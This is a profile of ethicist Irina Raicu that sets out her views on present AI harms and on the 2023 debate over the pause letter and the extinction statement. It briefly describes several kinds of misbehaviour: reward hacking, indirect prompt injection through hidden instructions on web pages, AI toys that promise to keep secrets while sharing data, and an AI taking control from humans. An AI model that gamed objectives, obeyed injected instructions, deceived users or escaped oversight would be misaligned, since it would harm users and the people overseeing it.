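# Irina Raicu on the present harms of AI and on existential risk

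## Who Irina Raicu is and what the 2023 dispute over AI risk was about

Irina Raicu directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University in California. She calls for attention to the harm AI systems already do, and treats some fears about AI's future as remote or uncertain. Her views are part of a dispute that became public in 2023, after many people signed two appeals about advanced AI, one for a pause in its development and one about the risk of human extinction. Researchers who study AI's current effects on people responded to both, often angrily.

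Raicu's program is part of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Applied ethics uses moral reasoning to address practical questions, such as how a company should build a product or how a government should regulate it. The center publishes guidance on such questions, holds public events and advises companies. Raicu is an author of its compendium "Ethics in Technology Practice". She also works with the industry she criticizes, and with colleagues has helped several companies develop their policies on responsible technology and AI.

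Raicu has degrees in English and law and is a certified information privacy professional. She came to the United States as a teenager in a refugee family, and the center's biography connects that background with her interest in the internet as a tool with ethical consequences worldwide. Besides AI, her work covers privacy, encryption, social media and unequal access to the internet. She served in the first cohort of San Jose's privacy advisory task force. She also belonged to the first working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with academics and civil-society groups. According to Climate One, she remains active there and led the organizing of a public conference on AI and the environment. Most of her shorter writing appears on the blog "Internet Ethics: Views from Silicon Valley", where she is the main author.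 Recent posts are about AI-powered toys and what people miss in "relationships" with chatbots.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the study and criticism of how AI systems affect people, mainly those systems already in use. People in this field worry most that companies and governments already use AI in unjust ways and that nobody is held accountable for the results. AI safety is work on preventing AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing severe harm or escaping human control. People in that field worry most that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. Many, though not all, are thinking of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

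Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to technical work on problems such as "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its assigned objective without doing what its designers wanted. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They also describe the two fields as diagnosing problems differently. If a program that screens job applicants keeps turning down qualified women, a safety researcher would tend to look for a fault in the objective that the developers gave it. An ethics researcher would ask whose past hiring decisions the program learned from, who chose to use it, and who is accountable to the women.

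### The pause letter

The first appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the day Bengio, who founded that Quebec research institute, co-signed.

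In it, the Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not quickly agree. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue.

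The Institute gave its reasons largely as questions. It asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. It then asked whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and whether they should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two questions concern existential risk. The proposed remedies were similarly mixed, and included new regulators, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

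The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The prominent signatories it listed in May 2023 include Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Danielle Allen, then a director of Harvard's center for ethics. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organizations. The other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign.

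Some people signed the letter without agreeing with all of it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, wrote to 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Many wanted to slow a commercial race or to get the attention of regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is too small and self-selected to give reliable proportions for the whole list, but it suggests that a signature is poor evidence that the signer expected extinction.

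People who refused to sign the letter had equally varied reasons. Murray (2023) reports that Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, shared his colleagues' concern but found too little in the letter about concrete dangers. He thought the real danger was that models seemed clever enough for people to use them for critical tasks but were less reliable than they looked. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he declined because the Institute had understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little.

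The requested pause did not happen.

### Why AI ethics researchers objected

The first work cited in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the risks of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The Institute cited it as evidence that AI can pose profound risks, and its authors did not welcome this. Mitchell, who had earlier overseen ethical AI research at Google, explained why in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the Institute's supporters. She said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

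On 31 March the four published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) named three continuing harms that they found missing from the letter: the exploitation of workers together with the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected that speaking of "powerful digital minds" treats software as an agent and shifts responsibility away from the companies that build and sell it. They asked for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and make builders liable for what their products put out. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants who face automated border controls and artists whose work companies had used without payment. They argued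 that the proper focus was "the very real and very present exploitative practices" of the companies, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

They also blamed longtermism, a moral view that gives great weight to the welfare of people in the far future. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* describes the critics' suspicion that longtermists care more about those future people than about people now alive. That may be true of some of the letter's backers, but it poorly describes the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, many of whom feared misinformation, job losses and concentrated power. The complaint that the letter neglected ongoing harms is stronger. The letter doesn't mention discrimination, underpaid labor or the taking of data, but some of its remedies, such as watermarking and liability,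 would help against present harms. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of its recommendations.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whose work the Institute had cited, objected on different grounds. She took existential risk seriously but thought it was a mistake to tie it to machines that did not yet exist. She had co-written a paper on how existing AI could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats, and she told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to make those dangers worse.

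The most detailed reply was AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were among the main risks of AI, and argued that the Institute had picked the speculative version of each:

- **Misinformation.** They doubted that language models would produce a flood of propaganda, because spreading disinformation is harder than writing it. The real trouble was careless reliance on the tools. The news site CNET had used one to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41.
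- **Work.** In place of the end of all jobs they pointed to a shift of power from workers to companies. Workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour.
- **Safety.** Users could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential details, and assistants with access to people's accounts would make such leaks more damaging. None of this required more capable models.

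Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a pause would fail, because language models were cheap to build and many people knew how. They preferred to apply the methods of product safety and consumer protection to each use separately.

Most of these replies include what people call the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute applied it to law, saying that a focus on hypothetical and long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The argument is partly factual, and the critics offered little measurement to support it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that "sci-fi worries" had diverted resources from pressing risks, but gave no figures. The Future of Life Institute answered that it took discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers seriously,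 had supported measures against them, and saw present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive". That answers the accusation of indifference, but leaves open whether, with limited public attention, one concern had in practice drawn attention away from the other.

### The extinction statement

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction or call for a particular policy. In a preamble, the Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

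The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, names Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed. The Center acknowledged in the release that the world must also deal with harms people were already experiencing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, cited COVID-19 to argue that institutions should be in place before a danger arrives.

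On the same day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. If they instead thought the danger would arise only after a scientific advance that nobody could predict, the paper argued, harms already under way were more urgent, and people could start reducing them at once. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan added that a person misusing AI would become dangerous well before an AI acting on its own, and that the rules industry leaders proposed would strengthen those leaders' own companies.

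The dilemma leaves out dangers that are some years away but still need early preparation, which was Hendrycks's point about pandemics. Lazar and colleagues partly allowed for this, since they wanted precautions against future risks and institutions that could handle present risks as well. Their disagreement was over what should come first. Bender was less accommodating and compared the signers to *Scooby-Doo* villains who point at a monster to hide their own practices, such as data theft and heavy energy use (quoted in Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). In *Scientific American* that August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna named wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

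Others refused to choose between present harms and future risks. In 2023, members of FAccT, the main research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, issued a statement about harms from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability". It urged policymakers to use the tools that research had already supplied. Gebru and Narayanan signed it, as did Andrew Critch and Zachary Kenton, who had signed the pause letter, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had signed the extinction statement. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who also signed, cited a policy group's view, reported by VentureBeat, that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention".

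Kasirzadeh later helped to measure the divide. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. About 95 percent were classed as disengaged, and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", which was more common on the ethics side. The open hostility of 2023 was therefore rare in the research literature. Roytburg and Miller found a similar separation among authors at twelve conferences, with 83 percent of collaborations staying within one field. Yet by their keyword count, about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both.

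## The present harms Raicu puts first

Raicu posted her fullest statement on AI's current harms on 29 March 2023, the day Bengio co-signed the pause letter. She had made the remarks eight days earlier, at a town hall on AI, privacy and consumer protection that California state senator Bill Dodd led, and was not replying to the letter. In an undated interview with Lifewire, excerpted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *AI may be Dangerous*, she said that badly designed and badly used systems had "already caused harm to many human beings", and contrasted this with fears that might never come true.

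### From a case to a demand

In *On AI and the Need for Consumer (Consumed?) Protection*, Raicu began by warning that AI is too broad a subject to judge as a whole. Using it to predict earthquakes raises different questions from using it to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The answers depend on the data the system uses, the setting and the kind of decision.

She concentrated on decisions about people. AI systems were already helping to screen job and loan applications, grade student essays and suggest who should get bail. When a bank buys a program to screen loan applications, the bank is the customer and can complain or change suppliers if the program works badly. An applicant who is turned down never chose the program and may not know it exists. Raicu asked whether people in this position are "less like consumers and more like the consumed". A law that protects only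 buyers would not protect them.

Raicu also said that developers had trained many models on personal data that companies or academic researchers had collected for other purposes, without people's consent. She disliked the slogan that data is "the new oil" because it suggests that everyone owns a well. She thought people were more like sheep that companies shear repeatedly.

Raicu used the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in October 2022, as her standard. Under it, people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems, discrimination by algorithms and abusive uses of their data. They should know when an automated system affects them and why it reached its result. Where appropriate, they should be able to opt out and reach a person who can fix a mistake. The rejected applicant often had none of these protections, and Raicu called the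 principles "extremely aspirational". She asked legislators to create new kinds of regulation and civil society to challenge how companies develop and deploy AI. She also warned that the push for a federal privacy law had come with pressure to override the stronger laws of California and a few other states.

The argument is strongest as a case for notice and appeal, because the applicant would have no way to contest an error even if the program were more accurate and less biased than the loan officers it replaced. The argument gives less reason to withdraw the program, since Raicu gave no error rates and did not compare it with human decisions, which can also be biased.

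Raicu (2020) had gone further in *10 Things You Should Not Do with AI (At Least For Now)*, where she told readers not to use AI to set prison sentences, decide bail, grade essays or look for terrorists by their facial features. The list gives no reasons, and its title leaves room for her to change her mind. By the time of the town hall, she was describing essay grading and bail recommendations as things AI already did.

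### Privacy and creative work

Raicu raised bias and privacy again when NBC Bay Area asked her about a meeting in Davos where AI leaders had discussed their fears, including military uses. In her undated comment in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Some of the Biggest Names in Tech Admit Fears About AI*, she said three other problems deserved more discussion: "perpetuating bias", effects on privacy, and the use of people's work without permission. The word "perpetuating" fits the earlier example of a hiring program that learned from past decisions.

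She said more about the other two in a podcast interview with Ian Krietzberg, then editor in chief of the newsletter The Deep View. The episode is undated, but Raicu mentions that ChatGPT came out about two years before, which places it around the end of 2024 or the start of 2025. She said early users of Facebook, Twitter and Flickr would have taken it for science fiction if a time traveler had told them that companies would one day break their photos and comments into small units and turn them into new text and images.

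People had long worried that companies would track them to sell them things or change their opinions. Now companies could also take what people had made and turn it into something else, with or without their consent. In Raicu's account, this further harms artists, who receive no payment for their work and may then have to compete with the system trained on it.

Raicu grew up in communist Romania. She told Krietzberg that American students often needed her to explain why privacy matters, while Romanian audiences did not. She asks whether people understand what will happen to what they post, whether they have a choice, and whether they can change their minds when they are older, but she doesn't tell them what they should or shouldn't post.

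In remarks to the Wall Street Journal, excerpted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Is AI Trustworthy* (2024), Raicu warned against typing specific health conditions or financial details into a general chatbot, because most companies' terms say that employees may read some conversations. She also thinks privacy depends on cybersecurity, which she considers badly neglected. On the podcast she mentioned indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

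She also wants society to decide which data sets to delete, and when. A law may limit data to its original purpose, but Raicu doubted that anyone would care about that purpose in a hundred years. She gave the example of the careful lists of Jewish residents that officials in some European countries kept and the Nazis later used. Such misuse is a severe but uncertain danger that may be decades away, so Raicu does not dismiss a fear merely because it is remote. This danger is more tractable than many because the data already exist and people can delete them now.

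### Misinformation, trust and the race to release

Raicu's comments on misinformation also start with an older technology, social media. In September 2023 she told Emerging Tech Brew that society had not yet worked out how to manage the damage from social media and now had a new wave to deal with. She said that the feeds that shape political engagement were still in place, and that generative AI could make fake material "more believable, easier to generate, faster". Her remarks appear in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *How Generative AI Could Influence the 2024 US Presidential Race* (2023).

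That spring, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that disinformation is easy to produce but hard to spread. Raicu's account is a partial answer, because the feeds spread it. But easily made fakes add much to the harm only if a lack of convincing material was limiting propagandists, and she gave no evidence that it was.

Raicu worries that AI can erode trust even when no one intends to deceive. In *Big Tech Companies are Burning Through Reservoirs of Trust With AI*, an undated essay for The Mercury News, she accused companies of overselling generative AI and pushing it on people who don't understand its limits. She argued that this disrupts both people's access to accurate information and their view of the organizations that adopt the tools, including government agencies and nonprofits. For example, if a city's chatbot invents a rule, residents may stop trusting the city as well as the software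 company.

She returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with the National Catholic Reporter. The reporter paraphrased her as saying that many people treat ChatGPT as a kind of super search engine, which is a problem because its answers can be wrong and people may stop thinking critically about them. In that part of the interview, the reporter quoted her directly about universities. She said teachers have long judged students by their essays, and "now we have to find other means to assess them".

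Raicu says companies release tools with such faults because of competition. In an undated Mercury News article, excerpted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Chatbots and the new AI*, she said that big companies fear "being left behind and overtaken" by smaller ones, while the smaller ones "are taking bigger chances". A large company with a reputation to protect might prefer to test a product for another year, but it could lose the market to a newcomer with less at stake. Each company then has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The reporter also paraphrases Raicu as saying that generative AI had suddenly given criminals a tool for phishing and ransomware.

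Many signatories of the pause letter also worried about a commercial race. Raicu's remedy is to change the incentives. She suggested to Krietzberg that companies could publish two or three clear paragraphs with each new model on what it is, where it fails and what effects it might have. They don't, she said, because nothing rewards them for it, but governments could demand it. She expected nothing from Congress and advised listeners to press states, counties and cities. She told the National Catholic Reporter that AI is "not God-given", that other people's choices shaped it and that "we can make different choices".

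A short disclosure would be easy to require, but it would do little about the race. A company can publish its model's known faults and still release the model too early, and the disclosure would omit any faults that nobody has looked for yet.

### Hidden energy use

The race also helps to hide the money and energy it takes to run AI. Raicu told Krietzberg that companies offer tools free to win users and absorb the expense. She made a similar point to Santa Clara Magazine, in an undated comment that appears in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Taking a Seat at Café AI*. She said people type "a cute prompt" into ChatGPT without realizing that it uses energy, because the tools don't show this energy use and were free, at least at first.

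In *AI Already had a Terrible Carbon Footprint. Now it's way Worse*, an undated opinion piece for the San Francisco Chronicle, Raicu cited a research team's estimate that ChatGPT uses half a liter of water for every 20 to 50 prompts and replies, or 10 to 25 milliliters per exchange. One person's use is trivial, so her case depends on the total across all users and on where the data centers draw their water and power.

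On the podcast Raicu urged people to skip uses they don't need, such as turning a document into a conversation between two artificial voices. She singled out image and video generators as the heaviest consumers. She also worried about competition for electricity, since data centers run hospital and national security systems as well as chatbots. At Santa Clara's conference on AI and the environment on 1 November 2024 (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *AI and the Environment*), a researcher had pointed out that the small nuclear reactors companies were proposing were still unproven and years away.

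She does not want people to give up AI on these grounds. She told Krietzberg that it could help track climate change, and that much useful AI works on ocean, weather or farm data, not personal information. She told Government Technology that local officials who care about sustainability are "pushing in the opposite direction" whenever they use generative AI, but added that it might sometimes be worth it. That undated remark appears in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *AI is an Energy hog, and Government Needs to be Aware*. Officials can't judge well whether a use is worth it without knowing how much energy it takes, so her demand for disclosure matters more here than her advice about individual prompts.

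### Chatbots, children and human relationships

At the end of the podcast, Raicu called AI's effect on children the most important challenge. She thinks the harm begins with a chatbot that agrees with the child, rephrases what the child says, never gets tired or angry, and has no needs of its own. A child who grows used to this must then deal with human beings, who are "much more needy, complicated, demanding", and Raicu thinks those harder relationships are the ones that shape people.

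In December 2025, Raicu extended the argument to adults in *The Flip Side of Interacting for too Long With a Chatbot*. She recalled how some ChatGPT users grieved when OpenAI replaced a model they had grown attached to, until the company temporarily brought it back. Her colleague Michael Meyer, an emeritus professor of philosophy, had argued that chatbots cannot, at least for now, replace a deep friendship. Raicu added that chatbots can distort people's understanding of the shallower relationships that fill most days.

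Her contrasting example was a dance class in which people change partners every few minutes. Each dancer has to adjust to someone of a different height, skill and mood, and put up with missed signals and stepped-on toes. Raicu calls this friction, and believes it teaches compromise and binds communities together. In 2026 she told the National Catholic Reporter that human relationships were "definitely at risk".

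The weak point in Raicu's argument is the idea that an undemanding chatbot companion makes other people harder to bear. This is plausible, but she cites no study that measured it. She admitted to Krietzberg that she was no psychologist and knew of no studies measuring whether chatbots make people less lonely. She used this lack of evidence to criticize companies that sell companions as a cure for loneliness, but it equally weakens her own suspicion that chatbots make loneliness worse. Researchers could settle much of this with the questionnaires psychologists have long had for measuring loneliness.

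Her point about business motives is stronger. A company earns more the longer a customer keeps talking, and Raicu noted that some companion chatbots ask users to pay for a higher tier to get more of certain messages. She raised the same objection to "grief bots", which imitate a dead person from the messages and recordings they left. She did not judge people who use one in the first month after a death, but she said no company designs such a bot to tell the mourner it is time to move on.

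AI toys raise several of these problems at once. Raicu's post *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti* (19 December 2025) discusses tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and by NBC News. The PIRG researchers found that most AI toys sold for children aged 3 to 12 use the same technology as adult chatbots, which the chatbot companies themselves do not recommend for children. One teddy bear could talk about subjects unsuitable for a child. Its maker withdrew it and put it back on sale a week later, after what the company called a rigorous review.

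Another toy told NBC's testers that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. At least one promised to keep a secret, although its maker's policy apparently allowed sharing conversations with other firms. Raicu has written about connected toys since 2015 and acknowledged that the issues were old. She thought they mattered more now because an Amazon search turned up over 1,000 AI toys, and because any phone with a free chatbot can serve as one.

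Much of the responsibility falls on parents, who may know little about the products. In an article from the second half of 2025, excerpted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Chatbot Barbie for Christmas*, Raicu urged parents to learn what AI companions are and can do, because children "don't appreciate the risks involved". The toy tests show that this remedy is limited, since a parent who reads the label and trusts the maker's assurances could still bring home a toy that mishandles a child's secrets.

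On the podcast, Raicu mentioned several lawsuits against Character AI, which offers chatbot characters, by parents whose children had harmed themselves. By her account, the parents claimed that the chatbots had prompted the self-harm or had made the children's existing troubles worse.

Such claims cover little of the harm she describes most fully. She pointed out that many other children were forming attachments to chatbots that would not lead to a lawsuit but might change how they understand human connections. A court can examine what a chatbot told a particular teenager much more easily than it can examine a slow change in what a generation expects from its friends.

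### Work

Raicu has said less about jobs than some of the coverage might suggest. The reporter, not Raicu, wrote in the National Catholic Reporter that companies have begun mass layoffs and credited AI, and that some of those claims are in doubt. On the podcast, Krietzberg said that employment in the creative industries was falling and that early studies showed an effect on freelancers. Raicu herself said that artists and designers fear being replaced by systems that learned from their work. When Krietzberg asked what the spread of AI-made art would do to society, she answered, "I don't think we know yet."

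She was fairly hopeful about art itself. She found the AI-made material of the time "pretty crappy", and expected people to keep wanting work by other people, much as theater survived the arrival of film. She also mentioned an opera-trained engineer, a colleague, who uses AI to help her compose. But Raicu conceded that many people are content with clichés, citing the near-identical Hallmark movies released every year. That should worry working artists, because audiences may go on valuing human art while the routine commissions that pay an illustrator's rent disappear. For those commissions, the software only has to be good enough for an undemanding client.

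## What Raicu says about existential risk and where she stands

Raicu has said little about existential risk. Her clearest comment, emailed to Lifewire in 2023, appears in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *AI may be Dangerous*. She said that fear of AI, or perhaps anger at some of its uses, was "absolutely warranted" because of the harm AI had already done. She added that some fears were about outcomes that "might be far into the future or might never come to pass".

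She doesn't call any of these outcomes impossible or give probabilities, and she doesn't say what the outcomes are. She could mean extinction, but she could also mean mass unemployment, which the same article discusses. She also doesn't argue that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

The comment combines two different reasons for worrying less about a danger. If the danger is far off, people may have time to prepare, and they need to decide when to start. If it may never arrive, they need to decide how much effort it deserves. A dam that engineers expect to fail in sixty years is a distant but likely danger, and repairs might have to begin now.

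The article that quotes Raicu makes her sound more dismissive than she was. Lifewire told readers in its headline not to "freak out too much yet", but Raicu had said that fear was warranted. The reporter then discussed the pause letter, which Raicu's quotation doesn't mention. Raicu has made no known public comment on either the pause letter or the extinction statement, and her views on other subjects don't reliably show whether she would have signed them.

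She did not bring up extinction in her long interview for The Deep View's podcast either, published on 11 February 2025 as *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. She told Krietzberg that people have "no idea" where generative AI will be in ten years and should be humble about what they know. She was thinking of social media, whose effects on society almost nobody had foreseen. But someone who can't tell where AI will be in ten years also can't be confident that its worst outcomes are more than ten years away.

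### "We need to do both"

Years before the dispute of 2023, Raicu answered a reverse version of the distraction argument. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum had argued in 2018 that work on biased algorithms drew attention away from longer-term challenges. They thought big technology companies supported this work because it always aimed to fix an AI system and never to replace it or do without one.

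In *False Dilemmas*, a blog post of 14 December 2018, Raicu replied that biased algorithms were already in use in criminal justice, welfare and hiring. She compared the criticism to telling firefighters to leave burning houses alone because the real issues were urban planning and global warming. "We need to do both," she wrote. She also disputed the claim that bias had taken over the field, pointing to a recent call for research proposals from the National Science Foundation and the Partnership on AI. It listed bias and fairness as one of seven topics, and safety, robustness and accountability as another.

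The longer-term challenges in that exchange concerned power and whether to use AI at all, so the post isn't about extinction. But its reasoning that repairing biased systems doesn't prevent anyone from asking larger questions also suggests that such repairs can continue alongside research on extreme risks.

Addressing both present harms and existential risk is harder than the fire comparison suggests, though. A city can employ both firefighters and urban planners because they are different people with separate budgets, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to decide what goes into it. Raicu wrote that the work needs many people at many levels, but she did not say how to divide scarce attention among them.

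She has also objected to treating AI ethics as a single subject. In 2021 the Pew Research Center published answers from 602 experts and others on whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused mainly on the public good by 2030. Raicu answered that this would probably take more than ten years, because many universities were not teaching AI ethics to future developers and many organizations had other goals. She then explained in *A New Report on Ethical AI* that she did expect progress by 2030. She increasingly found the term "AI ethics" too broad and hoped for narrower conversations about particular tools, data, settings and groups of people.

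This approach suits a program that recommends bail, because it is clear who uses the program and whom it affects. It suits existential risk less well, because many people who worry about that risk expect it to come from general abilities that a system would have no matter what it was used for.

### Power as a question for ethics

Raicu made her fullest statement about power in reply to critics of AI ethics, not to people in AI safety. Some critics of the technology industry had been saying that the trouble with AI was about power, justice or human rights rather than ethics. In *When It's About Power/Justice/Human Rights, It IS about Ethics*, published on 29 September 2023, Raicu and Jonathan Kwan argued that these critics misunderstand applied ethics. Kwan is a philosopher at New York University Abu Dhabi and a former fellow of the Markkula Center.

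They started with power. Sociologists and political scientists study who has power, while applied ethicists ask who should have it and which uses are morally legitimate. When a police department buys face recognition software, for example, a sociologist might trace who pushed for the purchase, and an ethicist would ask whether the police should have that ability at all.

Raicu and Kwan then argued that if justice is only one part of ethics, the slogan "it's about justice" leaves out rights, good and bad consequences, and virtues such as empathy. If justice includes all of those, it is just another name for ethics. They also argued that human rights law can't settle every conflict between rights and doesn't explain where rights get their moral authority.

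This convincingly explains what the word "ethics" means, but the critics were mostly complaining about how companies practice it. Raicu and Kwan acknowledged this, writing that the real target was a way of doing ethics that seemed too weak politically and that helped some companies avoid regulation. The researcher Kate Crawford had made that complaint in 2018, when she asked whether tech ethics was a "smokescreen" unless it dealt with concentrated power and public accountability.

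A company can hold an ethics workshop and leave the same three executives making every decision. Ethics covers power in principle, but a workshop may not discuss it. Raicu has an interest in such workshops because her center produces training materials for them, and the essay opens with a disclosure about the authors' jobs. In 2018 and again in 2023, she answered that society needs both ethics and law.

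The essay relates to existential risk only indirectly. Raicu and Kwan treat questions about legitimate power as part of applied ethics. Who should have the power to build extremely capable AI is one such question, but they do not discuss it.

### Human choices and human hopes

*The Vatican says AI risks destroying humanity* (O'Loughlin, 2026), a newspaper column of 6 March, drew on an interview with Raicu a few days after a conference of bishops, theologians and journalists in Minnesota. The phrase "destroying humanity" is the newspaper's and goes further than the passage O'Loughlin quotes from a new Vatican document. That passage warns of questions so radical that they threaten the human family's existence "as we have known it", which could mean a profound change in human life rather than its end. The risk Raicu named was to human relationships.

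Her remark that "we can make different choices" comes from this interview. She also told the National Catholic Reporter that some people at big technology companies understand that they and their children will have to live in the society they are shaping.

The remark about choices is a good answer to anyone who thinks the course of AI is fixed. It applies to extreme risks as much as to chatbots, since a company can also choose not to build a dangerous system. But it leaves unclear who "we" are. A parent, for example, can keep an AI toy out of the house but has almost no say in what OpenAI trains next.

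O'Loughlin describes Raicu as hopeful, although Raicu does not use the word in the remarks quoted. When Krietzberg asked her directly a year earlier, she expected success in some areas but not in others, and said, "I can't say that I'm hopeful overall." She was encouraged about privacy, because new laws were arriving and people were demanding more private products, but discouraged about cybersecurity.

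Krietzberg also suggested that much of the push for AI seemed anti-human. Raicu replied that AI itself is not anti-human, though some people use it in ways that are. In a Daily Beast article about people who worship AI, excerpted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Radical Movement to Worship AI as a New God*, the reporter paraphrased Raicu's similar view that people should treat these systems as tools and not as deities. In both cases she places responsibility with people, much as Gebru and her co-authors did when they objected to talk of "powerful digital minds".

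Raicu wrote about the Vatican again on 15 May 2026, this time about how people should judge AI. *Some Quotes from Pope Leo* quotes a message in which Pope Leo XIV said that AI's benefits and risks must be measured against the "integral development of the human person and society". This includes people's material, intellectual and spiritual well-being, and respect for human dignity and the world's different cultures. Most of the post is quotation, but Raicu adds that putting AI at the service of human beings requires pushing back against some claims by "even the best-intentioned technologists".

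An AI tutor that raised test scores but left children unable to think for themselves would fail the Pope's standard, and so would AI that caused human extinction. The standard is less useful for deciding between the two concerns, because it gives no way to compare a small chance of extinction with a near certainty that many children will learn less.

### How well the AI ethics label fits

Raicu belongs with AI ethics, judging by the subjects she works on. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Internet Ethics* page does not name existential risk among the topics of the program she directs. That is weak evidence of what she believes, but she also rarely writes about existential risk.

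She also shares the field's distrust of what companies say about their products. She told Krietzberg that the researchers and journalists who point out AI's drawbacks are the real optimists, because they think society can find better uses for it than summarizing emails. She said nearly every AI researcher she knew was a skeptic, though she preferred to call them realists. She advised state lawmakers to consult whoever teaches machine learning at their local university instead of "the Sam Altmans of the world". She meant that the researchers were realistic about marketing claims. Her remark isn't evidence that researchers dismiss existential risk, since Bengio and Hinton both signed the extinction statement.

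Some of her earlier views fit the label less well. In *Query Results*, a 2019 interview in Santa Clara Magazine, she discussed a text generator that OpenAI had decided not to release, partly because it could produce plausible fake news. Raicu disagreed with people who called the decision an empty gesture. She said few others had the resources to build such a tool, so holding it back would allow time for "guardrails or countermeasures". She thought technologists who saw that a discovery could help bring down democratic governments might have to withhold it while they worked on a defense.

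Four years later, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter used similar reasoning to ask for much more. OpenAI had held back one finished tool with an obvious misuse, while the institute wanted every laboratory to stop training systems whose abilities nobody yet knew. Someone could consistently support OpenAI's decision and oppose the pause.

Raicu also told Santa Clara Magazine that, in many areas, people would never want to live in a society where humans were no longer in charge. She was talking about accountability, and worried that people would hand over a decision to software and then blame the software for it. Her example was "bias laundering", in which people feed biased data through an algorithm designed by people with their own biases and then treat the result as objective. AI safety researchers also worry about humans losing control, but their concern is that a system might take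 it from them.

Raicu co-wrote her strongest statement about humanity's survival in *Ethics in Technology Practice* (Vallor, Green and Raicu, 2018), a set of teaching materials for technology companies. The three wrote that technological choices now have "existential" implications for future generations and for the survival and flourishing of humanity. The sentence is about technology in general, however, and the list of thirteen growing concerns that follows does not include extinction or an AI takeover. The closest item is declining human control over automated decisions in medicine, courts, the military and other fields.

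It's also unclear which of the three wrote the sentence. The next sentence includes the phrase "a future worth wanting", which is from the subtitle of a 2016 book by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, so she may have written most of the passage.

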